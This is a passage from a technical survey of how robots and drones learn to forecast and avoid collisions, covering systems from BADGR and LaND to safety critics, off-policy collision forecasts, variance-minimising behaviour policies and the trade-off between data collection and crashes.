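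Many of BADGR's recorded "collisions" did not involve contact. In the urban area, the software labelled a collision whenever the LIDAR detected an obstacle close by, because the researchers wanted to avoid damaging property. Off-road, it labelled a collision when the robot's motion dropped suddenly. The urban method requires a sensor that can already detect nearby obstacles, but the robot no longer needs that sensor once the camera network is trained.

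### Learning when a human would take over

LaND replaces the collision label with a disengagement, the moment when a human supervisor takes control. The robot drove on sidewalks while the supervisor walked nearby with a remote control and took over if the robot hit an obstacle or entered the street or a driveway, or was about to. The network learned to predict disengagements, and the planner chose actions to avoid them.

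The dataset covers 17.4 kilometres and six hours, with 1,926 takeovers, or one every 9 metres and about every 11 seconds. Kahn and colleagues do not say how many of these involved contact. They point out that companies testing autonomous robots collect such data anyway.

On 2.3 kilometres of new sidewalk, the trained robot drove an average of 87.5 metres between takeovers. Behavioural cloning, which trains a network to copy the recorded commands, averaged 13.4 metres. Behavioural cloning was at a disadvantage because much of the recorded driving came from imperfect controllers, not an expert. Kahn and colleagues removed the last 2 metres before each takeover from its training data, but the remaining driving was not necessarily good.

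In a separate test, the researchers drove LaND along 1.3 kilometres of new sidewalk, trained it further on the data from that drive, and tested it on the same stretch again. The average distance between takeovers rose from 101.2 to 218.3 metres, which means takeovers fell from about 13 to about 6. With so few takeovers, the improvement is plausible but its size is uncertain.

LaND's training procedure also makes its forecasts overstate the probability of a takeover. Takeovers made up a small part of the data, so half of the sequences in each training batch were chosen to end in one. If only a tenth of all sequences ended in a takeover, this sampling would multiply the predicted odds by nine, and the network would predict a 50% risk when the true risk was 10%. The planner can still use these scores to rank paths.

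### Crashing on purpose

In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) deliberately flew a cheap drone with a protective hull into objects 11,500 times, in 20 indoor environments and over 40 hours of flight. They argued that human demonstrations contain too few bad examples, because people don't fly drones into obstacles they can avoid.

At first, the drone flew straight in a random direction until it hit something. Later, it flew with the policy it had learned so far, so that it crashed where that policy failed. The software labelled images from the start of each flight safe and those from the end dangerous, and discarded the middle. A network then learned to classify a single image as safe or dangerous.

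For the straight flights, this is on-policy learning, because the network predicts whether it is safe to fly straight on and the drone did fly straight on. To choose the drone's direction, Gandhi and colleagues gave the network the left part, the right part and the whole of the current image. If the network predicted that the left part was safe to fly into and the right part wasn't, the drone turned left. This let them compare directions without giving the network any commands.

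The drone flew five times in each of six environments, two of which it had seen in training. The average distance before a collision ranged from 22 to 115 metres. A policy based on estimated depth always did worse, at 3 to 26 metres. Human pilots who saw only the camera image flew further than the drone in four environments, but the drone flew further in the other two, a narrow hallway with and without chairs.

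### Predicting when the next collision comes

In *Collision Replay*, Raistrick, Kulkarni and Fouhey (2021) had a simulated robot take random walks through 360 indoor environments, which produced 1.8 million images. After each collision, the software labelled the earlier positions with the number of steps left before impact. A network learned to predict the probability of each number of steps, up to "10 or more", for a given place and heading.

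The heading determines only the start of the movement, and the random walk determines the rest. The forecast is therefore on-policy, so it changes with how the robot wanders. Raistrick and colleagues give the example of a robot on a line, 20 steps from the nearest wall. If it moves towards that wall 90% of the time and away otherwise, it takes 25 steps on average to hit something. If it moves towards the wall 80% of the time, it takes 33.

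They reduced this dependence by using the earliest time when a collision becomes reasonably likely, instead of the average. Since some random walks go almost directly to the nearest obstacle, this time is close to the true distance. The method fails only if the data contain very few such direct paths. In new environments, the estimated distance to the nearest obstacle was off by 0.11 metres on average. A network trained on complete floor plans, without the simulated errors in the robot's movement, was off by 0.08 metres.

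Raistrick and colleagues also trained networks on the same simulated data with labels like those of Gandhi and colleagues, which record only whether a collision happened within a fixed number of steps. Networks trained to predict the full range of times were slightly more accurate even at predicting whether a collision would happen within that limit. Raistrick and colleagues did not use any of these predictions to steer a robot, so they have no collision rate to compare with the other systems.

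### What each system paid in crashes

| System | Training data | Collisions in the data | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to Fly by Crashing | 40 hours | 11,500 | 22 to 115 m per collision |
| 2017 car | 4 hours | Not reported, perhaps 330 to 5,100 | 52 m per collision |
| CAPs | 11 hours | Not reported | 4 of 5 laps of 75 m without a collision |
| BADGR, urban test | 42 hours | Not reported, many without contact | 25 of 25 runs reached the goal |
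| LaND | 6 hours | 1,926 takeovers, some without contact | 88 m per takeover |
| Collision Replay | 1.8 million simulated images | None in the real world | No driving test |

The drone crashed about every 12.5 seconds of flight. LaND's supervisor took over about every 11 seconds, so the off-policy robot failed about as often as a drone that was meant to crash. LaND used about a sixth as many failures in total, but we can't attribute that to off-policy learning, because a drone in a building and a robot on a sidewalk face different obstacles, and the researchers did not test either with more or fewer failures.

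These projects mainly made each failure less damaging. Gandhi and colleagues used replaceable hulls, BADGR's urban robot stopped short of contact, and LaND relied on a person to step in. None of them compared an on-policy and an off-policy learner after the same number of crashes.

### Navigation models in 2025 and 2026

Most current navigation models learn very little from real collisions. They imitate large amounts of successful driving, often from several robots or other sources. *X-Nav Technical Report* (2026) describes a humanoid robot's navigation model, which was trained on 8.55 million samples, about three-quarters of them for navigation and the rest for understanding images and language. For *RANGER* (2026), researchers collected 94 kilometres of demonstrations in simulation.

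Some of the data can now be collected without a robot. Prajapati, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Navigation Interface*, recorded 37 kilometres of movement by having people push a wheeled walker with a smartphone attached. The walker led them to take ramps rather than stairs, so a wheeled robot could follow the same routes. This method is cheap and safe, but people pushing a walker rarely run into walls, so the off-policy data it produces lacks coverage of the actions that cause crashes.

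For *Ratatouille* (2025), a robot drove itself around a university campus for 11 hours while an expert could override it. The model learned to imitate the resulting driving, including the expert's corrections. LaND, by contrast, would have treated each override as a failure that the model should learn to predict and avoid.

Navigation world models also test candidate commands before driving, but they predict what the camera would see, or a compressed version of it, instead of a collision probability. *OpenNWM* (2026) evaluates 80 command sequences at a time, each two seconds long. It generates three possible futures for each sequence and compares them with an image of the goal.

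A world model can learn from every image, whether or not a collision follows. But if the training data contain few collisions, the model may learn little about what happens when a robot drives into a wall, and it could predict a clear view beyond the wall. Comparing the predicted image with a goal image also does not directly penalise risk. Some systems still predict danger explicitly. The survey *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) describes one that predicts failure probabilities from the terrain and candidate speed commands.

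*NavWAM* (2026) trains a single model to predict future images and output the robot's actions directly, without a search. Its real-world test consisted of 24 runs in four indoor environments, too few to measure a low collision rate.

Current models that learn from collisions mostly do so in simulation. *From Seeing to Experiencing* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to a version of ViNT, a navigation model first trained on recorded drives. The model's success rate in the simulator rose from 27% to 39%, and its collision cost fell from 2.01 to 1.41. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports a similar gain for NavDP, another pretrained model. Further training taught it to reject paths that came too close to obstacles, and its success rate in unfamiliar environments rose from 52.0% to 58.7%.

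Robots can also keep learning after deployment. In *AllDayNav*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a system that sets its own practice tasks in a new building and reached success rates close to 100%. Its reward measures how closely the robot's view matches an image of the goal. A collision therefore matters only if it stops the robot from reaching the goal, so the success rate does not measure how often the robot bumped into things.

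Han, Kim and Kim (2026) again used real collisions in *DevGRU*. They argued that models such as ViNT and NoMaD crash in narrow indoor spaces partly because their training data is mostly collision-free. They first trained their own model on about 10,000 samples of collision-free driving. Then they let it drive, recorded where it crashed, and computed the path it should have taken, which gave them about 10,000 more samples. One crash can produce several samples, and they do not report the number of crashes.

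They tested four models on nine indoor routes, twice each. A run succeeded only if the robot reached the goal in time and without a collision. They published average scores, not the number of successes, but the scores allow a rough reconstruction:

| Model | Successful runs, out of 18 | Distance driven per failed run |
|---|---|---|
| NoMaD | 0 | about 12 m |
| ViNT | 3 | about 26 m |
| NavDP | 11 | about 90 m |
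| DevGRU | 15 | about 220 m |

On these figures, ViNT and NoMaD failed more often per metre than the 2017 car, which had learned from four hours of its own driving. This doesn't show that the older method was better, because the car only had to keep moving through a building it had trained in, while the newer models had to reach a goal on unfamiliar routes. Some of the newer models' failures may also have been timeouts. DevGRU went much further between failures than the 2017 car, and about as far as the further-trained LaND went between takeovers, but DevGRU's figure is based on only three failed runs.

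DevGRU had other advantages over ViNT and NoMaD, including a depth camera, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the collision data. Han and colleagues tested the effect of the collision data separately on two more routes. Adding the data raised a score that combines success and path length from 0.25 to 0.49, though the average share of the route covered fell from 82% to 73%. Also letting the robot correct errors in its estimate of the next waypoint's position raised the score to 0.73.

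## Choosing how the robot behaves while it collects data

### Coverage

To forecast what would happen if it always drove forward, a robot must sometimes drive forward from every state it reaches, including the one next to the wall. If it never does so from some states, the learner still produces forecasts, but they can be meaningless.

If a vehicle in the corridor of the Collision task always turns away in state 8, and each state has its own weight, the forecast for state 8 never changes because turning away has a ratio of 0. If that forecast starts at 0, the forecasts for the earlier states also settle at 0, and driving on looks safe. If it starts at 1, they settle at the correct values for a wall that always causes a crash, but they would settle at the same values if hitting the wall were harmless. The forecasts therefore depend on the designer's starting value and not on what happens at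 the wall.

*Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2024) uses a weaker condition. The robot may also skip a move that the target policy would make, as long as the expected outcome after that move is zero. For a collision forecast, those are the moves after which the target policy would never crash. The condition therefore exempts only moves that we have no safety reason to avoid, and it doesn't help in the corridor, where every forward move leads towards a crash.

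### Trading crashes for time

Coverage requires the vehicle to go forward sometimes, but it doesn't have to do so often. Let q now be the probability of going forward in each of the last four states. An approach then ends in a crash with probability q⁴, and the crash has a weight of 1/q⁴.

| Probability of going forward, q | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an approach ends in a crash | 66% | 6.25% | 0.16% |
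| Weight of each crash | 1.5 | 16 | 625 |
| Steps of driving per crash | 9 | 70 | 2,340 |
| Crashes needed at the 10% wall | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Steps needed at the 10% wall | 8,100 | 63,000 | 2.1 million |

The last two rows apply the earlier calculation to a wall where driving on causes a crash 10% of the time, with bootstrapping, one weight per state and a forecast error of 10%. If each step took half a second, as on White's Create, collecting the data would take a little over an hour with q at 0.9, about nine hours at 0.5 and twelve days at 0.2.

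Caution therefore spreads the same 90 crashes over more driving, which is worth something only if the vehicle does useful work while it drives.

With the cruder method that reweights complete outcomes, caution can even increase the number of crashes needed. At the wall that always causes a crash, it needs about 34 crashes when q is 0.9, 94 when q is 0.5 and almost 100 when q is 0.2.

A very cautious vehicle can also satisfy coverage and still fail to collect the data it needs. With q at 0.2, there is a one in five chance that 1,000 approaches to this wall include no crash, in which case forecasts that started at zero would still be zero.

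### Making the necessary collisions cheap

If we can't reduce the number of crashes, we can try to make each one less harmful. A vehicle's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so a crash at half the speed involves a quarter of the energy.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) built vehicles that slow down where their collision predictions are uncertain. The predictor works like the action-conditioned networks described earlier, except that it gives one probability for the whole sequence of commands, which include speed.

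A single network can make a confident but wrong prediction about a scene unlike any in its training data, so Kahn and colleagues combined two ways of estimating uncertainty. The first, bootstrap resampling (unrelated to bootstrapping in TD learning), trains several networks, each on a random sample drawn from the data with replacement. Their predictions tend to be similar for familiar scenes and to differ for unfamiliar ones. The second, dropout, switches off random units in a network so that its output varies from one run to the next. The simulated vehicle used 50 networks, but the real ones used only five because they had to react in real time.

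Each run of a network produces a score f. The cautious collision probability is

P = L(mean of f + u × standard deviation of f)

where L(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)) turns a score into a probability, and u sets how much the uncertainty counts. A mean score of −2 corresponds to a probability of 12%. With u = 1, a standard deviation of 0.2 raises this to 14%, and a standard deviation of 2 raises it to 50%. Kahn and colleagues applied the correction to the score because L flattens out near 0 and 1, which would hide large disagreements between the networks.

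The vehicle then compares a fixed set of plans by their cost:

Cost = task cost + P × collision penalty × speed²

The task cost increases with the difference between the vehicle's speed and its desired speed. Where P is high, the vehicle chooses slow plans, because halving the speed cuts the collision term to a quarter even if P stays the same. As the vehicle collects data and the networks' predictions become more similar, P falls in safe places and the vehicle speeds up.

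In simulation, a drone learned to fly past a single cylindrical obstacle at 0.5 metres per second. Each experiment had 20 rounds of 20 flights, with retraining after each round. With u at zero, the drone came close to the desired speed but had high-speed collisions during training. Raising u made the collisions fewer and slower. It also slowed learning, and with large values of u the drone never reached full speed.

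Kahn and colleagues tested whether the drone was safer only because it was more cautious overall. When they replaced the uncertainty with a constant, the three smaller constants did not make the drone safer, and the largest made it much safer but far too slow. Raising the collision penalty with u set to zero did not reduce collisions either. The benefit seems to come from slowing down in the right places.

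In another test, a real drone had to fly around one obstacle at 1.6 metres per second. Its training started from six flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes. During training, a pilot took over whenever a crash was imminent, and the software recorded each takeover as a collision. Over five experiments with each setting, accounting for uncertainty led to substantially fewer collisions, especially fast ones, but the drone ended up flying too slowly.

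The third vehicle was a one-tenth-scale car that the researchers allowed to crash at its full desired speed of 1.2 metres per second. Accounting for uncertainty reduced crashes above 0.6 metres per second by 13%. With or without it, the trained car avoided collisions in almost 70% of its runs. The 13% reduction is the only one the paper quantifies, and it is weak evidence. The researchers ran only two experiments of about 15 minutes for each setting, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

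### Whether a slow bump is informative about a fast crash

Learning from slow collisions works only if the results carry over to higher speeds. Speed is part of the action, so data from slow driving does not cover a target policy that drives fast. Importance sampling can't correct for this, so the network has to generalise from slow speeds to higher ones.

Some of what the network learns from slow driving should carry over to full speed, such as what an obstacle looks like. But the slow data can also be misleading. The car's plans lasted two seconds, in which it would travel 1.2 metres at 0.6 metres per second and 2.4 metres at full speed. Driving towards an obstacle 1.5 metres away would count as safe in the slow data but end in a crash at full speed. To predict the crash, the network must have learned how distance depends on speed, which is hard if all the slow drives had about the same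 speed. Skids and rollovers may not happen at low speed at all, so the slow data may contain no examples of them.

Kahn and colleagues illustrate one training process on the real drone. In the first round, the drone flew slowly and did not collide. In the second, it flew faster and hit the obstacle, and in the third, it flew fast and avoided it. In this example, training on slow flight was not enough to prevent a collision at a higher speed, though the researchers did not train a network on slow drives alone and test it on fast ones.

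*RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) provides better evidence. It trained a one-tenth-scale car to drive off-road as fast as possible, starting with a low speed limit that rises as the software's predictions become more certain. Several networks each predict a distribution of future rewards, and the software averages only the worst outcomes in the combined distribution. For example, if there is a 5% chance of a reward of 0 and otherwise the reward is 100, the overall average is 95, but the average of the worst 10% is 50. The speed limit rises only while going faster would improve the average of the worst outcomes.

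The RACER paper compared its method with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method. It trained each version five times in simulation, for 250,000 steps each time, and counted how often the car rolled over.

| | Rollovers, flat ground | Rollovers, bumpy ground | Final speed, flat ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 287 | 363 | 5.9 m/s |
| RACER without the rising speed limit | 108 | 152 | 6.9 m/s |
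| RACER | 69 | 100 | 6.8 m/s |

The rising speed limit prevented about a third of the rollovers and hardly changed the final speed. Slow driving therefore seems to help the car learn to drive fast, at least when the speed increases gradually. Otherwise, those rollovers should have happened later, once the limit had risen. However, much of the slow driving was successful, so the result doesn't show that slow crashes in particular are informative. The car also rolled over many times even with the rising limit.

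On the real car, RACER failed twice during training, neither time above 2 metres per second. Soft actor-critic failed four times, twice above that speed. RACER also ended up faster, at 3.3 metres per second compared with 2.9. The failure counts are too small to show how large the benefit is. Stachowicz and Levine aim only to reduce failures, and they point out that full-scale autonomous cars would need a true safety constraint.

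### The behaviour policy with the lowest variance

Another approach is to compute the behaviour policy that gives the most accurate estimate from a given number of runs. Researchers have developed this idea mainly for off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's average outcome and can serve as a safety test.

Hanna, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search*, derive the ideal behaviour policy for a deterministic environment with positive outcomes. It should produce each possible run with probability

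(probability under the target policy) × (outcome of the run) / (average outcome)

Under the ideal policy, the importance sampling ratio is the average outcome divided by the outcome of the run. Multiplying the outcome by this ratio gives the average outcome exactly, so a single run is enough. But the formula contains the average we are trying to estimate, so in practice we can only approximate the ideal policy.

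If we extend the formula to a signal that is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, the ideal behaviour policy gives runs without a crash a probability of zero, so it crashes every time.

This can still mean fewer crashes overall. Suppose we want to know how often a careful driver hits a wall. The driver turns away in 99 out of 100 approaches and drives on in the other, and driving on always causes a crash. To estimate the crash rate to within 10% by watching this driver, we would need about 9,900 approaches, including 99 crashes. With a vehicle that always drives on, one crash is enough, because we already know how often the driver drives on and only have to find out what happens at the wall.

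At the 10% wall, always driving on mostly saves time. It would take 900 approaches, with 90 crashes, while watching the careful driver would take 100,000 approaches, with about 100 crashes. Hanna and colleagues likewise expect little improvement when all the variance comes from the environment.

The algorithm starts with the target policy and gradually changes it. After each batch of runs, it makes the actions in each run more likely, in proportion to the square of the run's weighted outcome. Because the outcome is squared, a crash scored as −1 has the same effect as one scored as +1. If runs without a crash score 0, only crashes change the policy, and each one makes similar crashes more likely.

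Hanna and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small grid. When the target policy was only partly trained, 100 runs from the final behaviour policy gave a mean squared error 85% lower than 100 on-policy runs did. The reduction was 31% when the target policy was fully trained. In another test, one move ended the run with a reward of 50. When the target policy rarely made this move, the algorithm reduced the variance by having the behaviour policy make it more often. It would have done the same if the move had been a crash with a reward of −50.

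*Behaviour Policy Optimization* (2025) extends the approach to target policies that are still improving while the robot collects data, and reports more stable and efficient learning than with on-policy methods.

### Limiting the expected harm

Chen and colleagues add a limit on harm. Their method, SCOPE, looks for the behaviour policy b that solves

Minimise Var(G_b) subject to C(b) ≤ (1 + τ) C(π)

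G_b is the reweighted outcome of a run under b, and C is the expected total cost of a run, where the cost can be any measure of harm. The tolerance τ sets how much more harmful the behaviour policy may be than the target policy. SCOPE estimates future outcomes and costs from previously recorded data, then works backwards from the last step of a run, applying this limit in every state.

In a simulated grid, the best method without a safety limit had 1.6 times the cost per run of following the target policy. SCOPE, with τ at zero, had about 0.85 times the cost and was only slightly less accurate for the same number of runs. To match the accuracy that on-policy evaluation reached at a total cost of 1,000, SCOPE needed a total cost of 425 and the unlimited method 880. On five simulated robot tasks, SCOPE needed between 425 and 746, while the unlimited method needed between 615 and 1,136 and exceeded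 the cost of on-policy evaluation on three tasks.

SCOPE's limit makes sense when the alternative is to run the target policy. But it gives no protection when we predict what would happen if a vehicle always drove forward into a wall. The target policy crashes on every approach, so the limit allows the behaviour policy to crash on every approach too.

*SaVeR* (Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak, 2024) instead compares the behaviour policy with a default policy known to be safe. Each run receives a safety score, and the total must stay within a chosen percentage of what the default policy would have scored. The algorithm runs the default policy to build up a safety margin, then uses that margin for more informative runs.

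Mukherjee and colleagues also prove that this can fail. Their example has three actions: the default, with a safety score of 0.5, a second that scores slightly more, and a third that scores 0. The third action's outcome has a variance of 0.25, compared with 0.001 for the others, so it needs the most sampling. If the target policy chose all three equally often, the most accurate plan would use the third action 89% of the time. With a tolerance of 5%, a vehicle that took the default action the rest of the time could use the third only 5% of the time. They show that no algorithm that respects the limit can then approach the accuracy of the best unlimited plan at the usual rate.

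Collision forecasting has the same structure, because driving on is both the harmful action and the informative one. If the default is always to turn away and we allow at most one crash per 100 approaches, collecting the 90 crashes at the 10% wall takes at least 9,000 approaches instead of 900.

SaVeR did better where safety and information conflicted less. In four simulated problems, one based on film ratings, it stayed within its safety limit and had lower errors than a method that followed the target policy whenever the safety budget allowed.

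SCOPE and SaVeR also do not use the bootstrapped forecasts found in most of the collision work. SCOPE reweights the rewards of complete runs, and Chen and colleagues leave an extension to TD learning for future work. SaVeR assumes we know the probabilities of moving between states.

If a route looks safe in a simulator, a behaviour policy designed with that simulator may rarely take it. If the route is actually dangerous, the few crashes there will have large weights and make the estimate noisy. In *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of problem by searching for the environment changes that would most increase each method's variance. The variance of two earlier methods, including the one by Hanna and colleagues, rose more than that of on-policy sampling.

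Their own method minimises the variance under the worst plausible changes. Its variance rose the least in tests on randomly generated problems and a stock-ordering task. However, its objective doesn't limit harm, so using it to learn collision forecasts would still favour crashing.

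## Turning a collision forecast into avoidance

The simplest way to act on a collision forecast is a reflex. The designer chooses a threshold and a response, such as braking, and the robot responds whenever the forecast exceeds the threshold. *The Frost Hollow Experiments* (Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues, 2022) calls this Pavlovian control, after the dogs that learned to salivate at a sound that came before food. Learning changes when the robot responds, but not how. The robot also responds to a collision itself, in case the forecast missed it.

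In 2014, Joseph Modayil and Richard Sutton gave a robot a reflex of this kind, which switched off the motor when the robot predicted a stall. *Making Meaning* (Kearney and Oxton, 2019) lists their work, along with work on a prosthetic arm and a laser welder, as a practical use of general value functions for reactive behaviour. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) combines this kind of reflex with learning from rewards.

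According to Pilarski and colleagues, the best threshold depends on how far ahead the forecast looks, how long the response takes to work and how accurate the forecast is. Discounting makes the threshold harder to choose, because the forecast then depends on both how likely a crash is and how soon it would happen. Suppose the forecast is 1 for a certain crash on the next step and is multiplied by 0.9 for each further step. If a robot has to start braking four steps before a crash, the forecast at that distance from a solid wall is 0.729, so a threshold of 0.7 works.

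If continuing to drive causes a crash only 10% of the time, the forecast at the same distance is 0.073 and the robot doesn't brake. Lowering the threshold to 0.07 makes it brake, but it then also brakes about 25 steps before a solid wall. A predictor that gives a probability for each future step avoids this problem because the designer can set the acceptable risk and the lead time separately.

### How a reflex changes the data

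*Continually Learned Pavlovian Signalling Without Forgetting for Human-in-the-Loop Robotic Control* (2023) describes a robot arm that backed away slightly and changed direction when its forecast of contact passed a threshold. The arm learned while it worked, with no prior training. The experiment tested whether the arm kept avoiding contact as it repeated its motions, comparing ordinary TD, gradient-TD and a look-ahead version of TD.

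Continuing to avoid contact is difficult because each success gives the learner a case without contact. For example, suppose the vehicle is in state 8 of the corridor, at the wall that always causes a crash. It turns away when its forecast for that state is above 0.5 and drives on otherwise. The forecast starts at 0, and the step size is 0.1.

The vehicle crashes on its first seven visits, which raises the forecast to 0.52, and turns away on the eighth. An on-policy learner records an outcome of 0 for that visit and lowers the forecast to 0.47, so the vehicle crashes on the next visit. The vehicle then alternates between crashing and turning away. An on-policy forecast averages the outcomes that occur, so it can stay near the threshold only if the fraction of visits that end in a crash is also near the threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the vehicle would crash on about nine visits in ten.

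An off-policy learner that forecasts collisions under the policy "always drive forward" gives turning away an importance sampling ratio of 0. Turning away therefore leaves the forecast at 0.52, and the vehicle never crashes there again. This advantage of off-policy learning does not depend on how many crashes the learner needs to make its first forecast.

However, the vehicle has also lost coverage in state 8, so its forecast there will never reach the correct value of 1. If someone removes the wall, the forecast will stay at 0.52 and the vehicle will keep turning away from empty space. A crash eventually corrects a forecast that is too low, because the vehicle drives on, but a forecast that is too high stays wrong because the vehicle turns away.

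### A backup policy that takes over

A fixed response such as braking may not be enough when the obstacles move. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues (2024) used a learned backup policy instead. They simulated a robot arm in three settings: an asteroid and a space station circling the arm on known paths, balls flying at it from random directions, and a person reaching for random points nearby.

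A backup policy was first trained to evade obstacles. A separate task policy then proposed actions, and before the arm took each one, a simulator tested what would happen if the arm took that action and then followed the backup policy. If the simulation ended in a collision, the arm took the backup policy's action instead. As long as the simulator predicts the obstacles correctly, that action continues an escape already found to be collision-free.

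The forecast therefore predicts what would happen if the arm took this action and then tried to evade. After the first action, its target policy is the backup policy, which Kiemel and colleagues stopped training beforehand, so the correct forecast stays the same while the task policy learns.

The table gives the average time until a collision when the task policy chose actions at random.

| Protection | Asteroid and space station | Thrown balls | Person reaching |
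|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 s | 3.3 s | 3.4 s |
| Braking to a stop | 14 s | 21 s | 32 s |
| Backup policy, looking 0.1 s ahead | 7 s | 10 s | 11 s |
| Backup policy, looking 0.5 s ahead | 170 s | 64 s | 63 s |
| Backup policy, looking 2 s ahead | over 2,000 s | 160 s | 72 s |
| Backup policy, looking 3 s ahead | over 2,000 s | 116 s | 65 s |

Simulating only 0.1 seconds ahead was worse than braking, because the simulator often detected collisions too late to evade them. Simulating two seconds ahead nearly eliminated collisions with the asteroid and the space station, and the backup policy replaced only 7.5% of the actions. The longer simulation helped much less with the person, whose next target had to be guessed. When Kiemel and colleagues made the person's movements predictable, the average time until a collision rose from 72 to over 2,000 seconds.

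Simulating half a second or more took longer than the movement itself, so a real arm could not run the simulation in time. Kiemel and colleagues therefore trained a network on simulated escapes to predict the probability of a collision from the state and the proposed action. The network used less than a fifth of the available time, and it could learn how likely a person was to move in each direction instead of relying on a single guess about the movement.

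The network's risk threshold determines how often the backup policy replaces an action. In one comparison, the arm had to reach a series of targets near the person. Changing the threshold so that the backup policy initially replaced 7.5% of actions instead of 6.5% raised the average time until a collision from 96 to 191 seconds, but cut targets reached per second from 0.79 to 0.49.

All the training collisions happened in simulation. Kiemel and colleagues then ran a trained policy on a real robot arm, assuming that the asteroid and the space station moved as they had in training.

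### Comparing the driver with the alternatives

Many emergency braking systems react to distance or time to collision, whatever the driver is about to do. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*, instead compared the value of letting an automated driver continue with the value of other actions. Their safeguard takes over when

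Q(best alternative) − Q(driving policy) > 1

The reward is 5 for every 0.75 seconds without a collision and 0 after a collision. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a horizon of 12 steps, or nine seconds, the total reward for driving without a collision is about 46. If a completely safe alternative exists, the safeguard takes over when the driving policy has more than about a 2% chance of crashing immediately. A crash on the last step would lose only one discounted reward, so the safeguard would take over only if the chance of that crash were above 35%.

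This safeguard stays off unless another action is better, whereas a reflex responds to high risk even when the response does not help. Cao and colleagues also allowed the safeguard to act only when the car was closer to the car in front than a worst-case rule permits. That rule requires enough room to stop if the car in front brakes as hard as it can.

The values were estimated by simulating many possible continuations of the traffic before each decision. Each combination of driving policy and safeguard was tested in 15,000 simulated highway drives of up to 30 seconds, in which the other drivers were deliberately aggressive.

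| Driving policy and emergency actions | Collisions with a worst-case safeguard | Collisions with the new safeguard | Interventions per 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in lane; braking only | 61 | 54 | 93, reduced to 58 |
| Stays in lane; braking and lane changes | 66 | 43 | 96, reduced to 51 |
| Changes lanes; braking and lane changes | 106 | 78 | 168, reduced to 81 |

The difference between 61 and 54 collisions could easily be due to chance. The other two reductions are more convincing, and the drop in interventions is clear in all three cases. The safeguard's simulator already contains models of how other drivers behave, so the safeguard does not have to learn about collisions from real ones.

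### Safety critics

A safety critic is a learned estimate of the probability of future failure after a given action in a given state. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained one as part of a method called SQRL. Its Bellman equation, which relates the estimate for one step to the estimate for the next, is

Q(s, a) = I(s) + [1 − I(s)] × γ × E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here I(s) is 1 if s is a failure state and 0 otherwise, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the policy would choose there. The critic is a GVF whose target policy is the robot's own policy, except that the first action can be any action. When γ = 1, Q is the probability of ever failing.

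For the coin-tossing vehicle in the corridor with γ = 1, driving forward from state 8 has a risk of 1 because it always causes a crash, and turning away has a risk of 0. Driving forward from state 7 takes the vehicle to state 8, where it tosses a coin, so the risk is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. The risk of driving forward is 0.25 from state 6 and 0.125 from state 5.

Suppose the critic blocks any action with an estimated risk above 0.2. The vehicle may then drive forward from state 5 but has to turn away in state 6. In SQRL, the policy chooses among the remaining actions. If every candidate exceeds the limit, the robot takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

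A critic can learn off-policy from stored experience without importance sampling ratios. Like the action-conditioned networks, it takes the first action as an input. For the second action, the learner can use what the current policy would do in s′, even if the robot did something else there. A recorded step is therefore still useful after the policy has changed.

### Why avoidance is harder than prediction

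The veto in the example changes the vehicle's policy, so the estimates used to justify the veto are out of date. The table shows the probability of a crash if the vehicle drives forward now and then behaves in one of three ways.

| Behaviour after this step | From state 5 | From state 6 | From state 7 | From state 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always drives forward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
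| Turns away whenever the risk is too high | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Whether the vehicle will crash if it goes straight does not depend on how its own driving changes, so all the data it collects can contribute to one estimate. If the forecast instead assumes that the vehicle does its best from here, the answer changes each time the vehicle gets better at avoiding the wall. Once the critic takes the veto into account, it lets the vehicle drive as far as state 8 and turn there.

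This is less wasteful than turning in state 6, but it relies on the veto in state 8. If that veto failed one time in ten, driving forward from state 7 would have a 10% risk instead of zero. A forecast for "always drive forward" would not have this problem, but using it as a veto would stop the vehicle from approaching any wall, even one it could easily avoid.

SQRL trains the critic and the policy together so that each can adjust to the other. It first does this in an environment where failures are acceptable, such as a simulator or a slower version of the task. During this phase, it favours actions just below the risk threshold, which give the most information about where the boundary is. The robot then learns a harder task with the critic in place.

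Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL in three simulated environments and compared it with soft actor-critic, which had the same pre-training but no safety critic. In a navigation task, SQRL's agent fell into a lava pit in 1% of attempts while learning. A four-legged robot learning to walk faster fell about 5% of the time with SQRL and about three times as often without the critic. A robot hand learning to rotate a cube dropped it less often with SQRL than with any other method, but soft actor-critic became better at rotating it.

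These figures cover only the second phase of training, so they show that the critic made failures rarer on the new task, but not that it reduced the total across both phases. Failures in the first phase may be acceptable if it takes place in a simulator or a padded room. The guarantee that Srinivasan and colleagues prove assumes that the critic is accurate after pre-training, that its data covered the situations in the new task, and that a safe action always exists.

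### Separate policies for the task and for recovery

SQRL uses one policy both to complete the task and to stay safe, and the two aims can conflict. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) divides the work between two policies. The task policy learns only to complete the task. When the critic's risk estimate for the task policy's proposed action exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy takes over and chooses actions to lower the risk.

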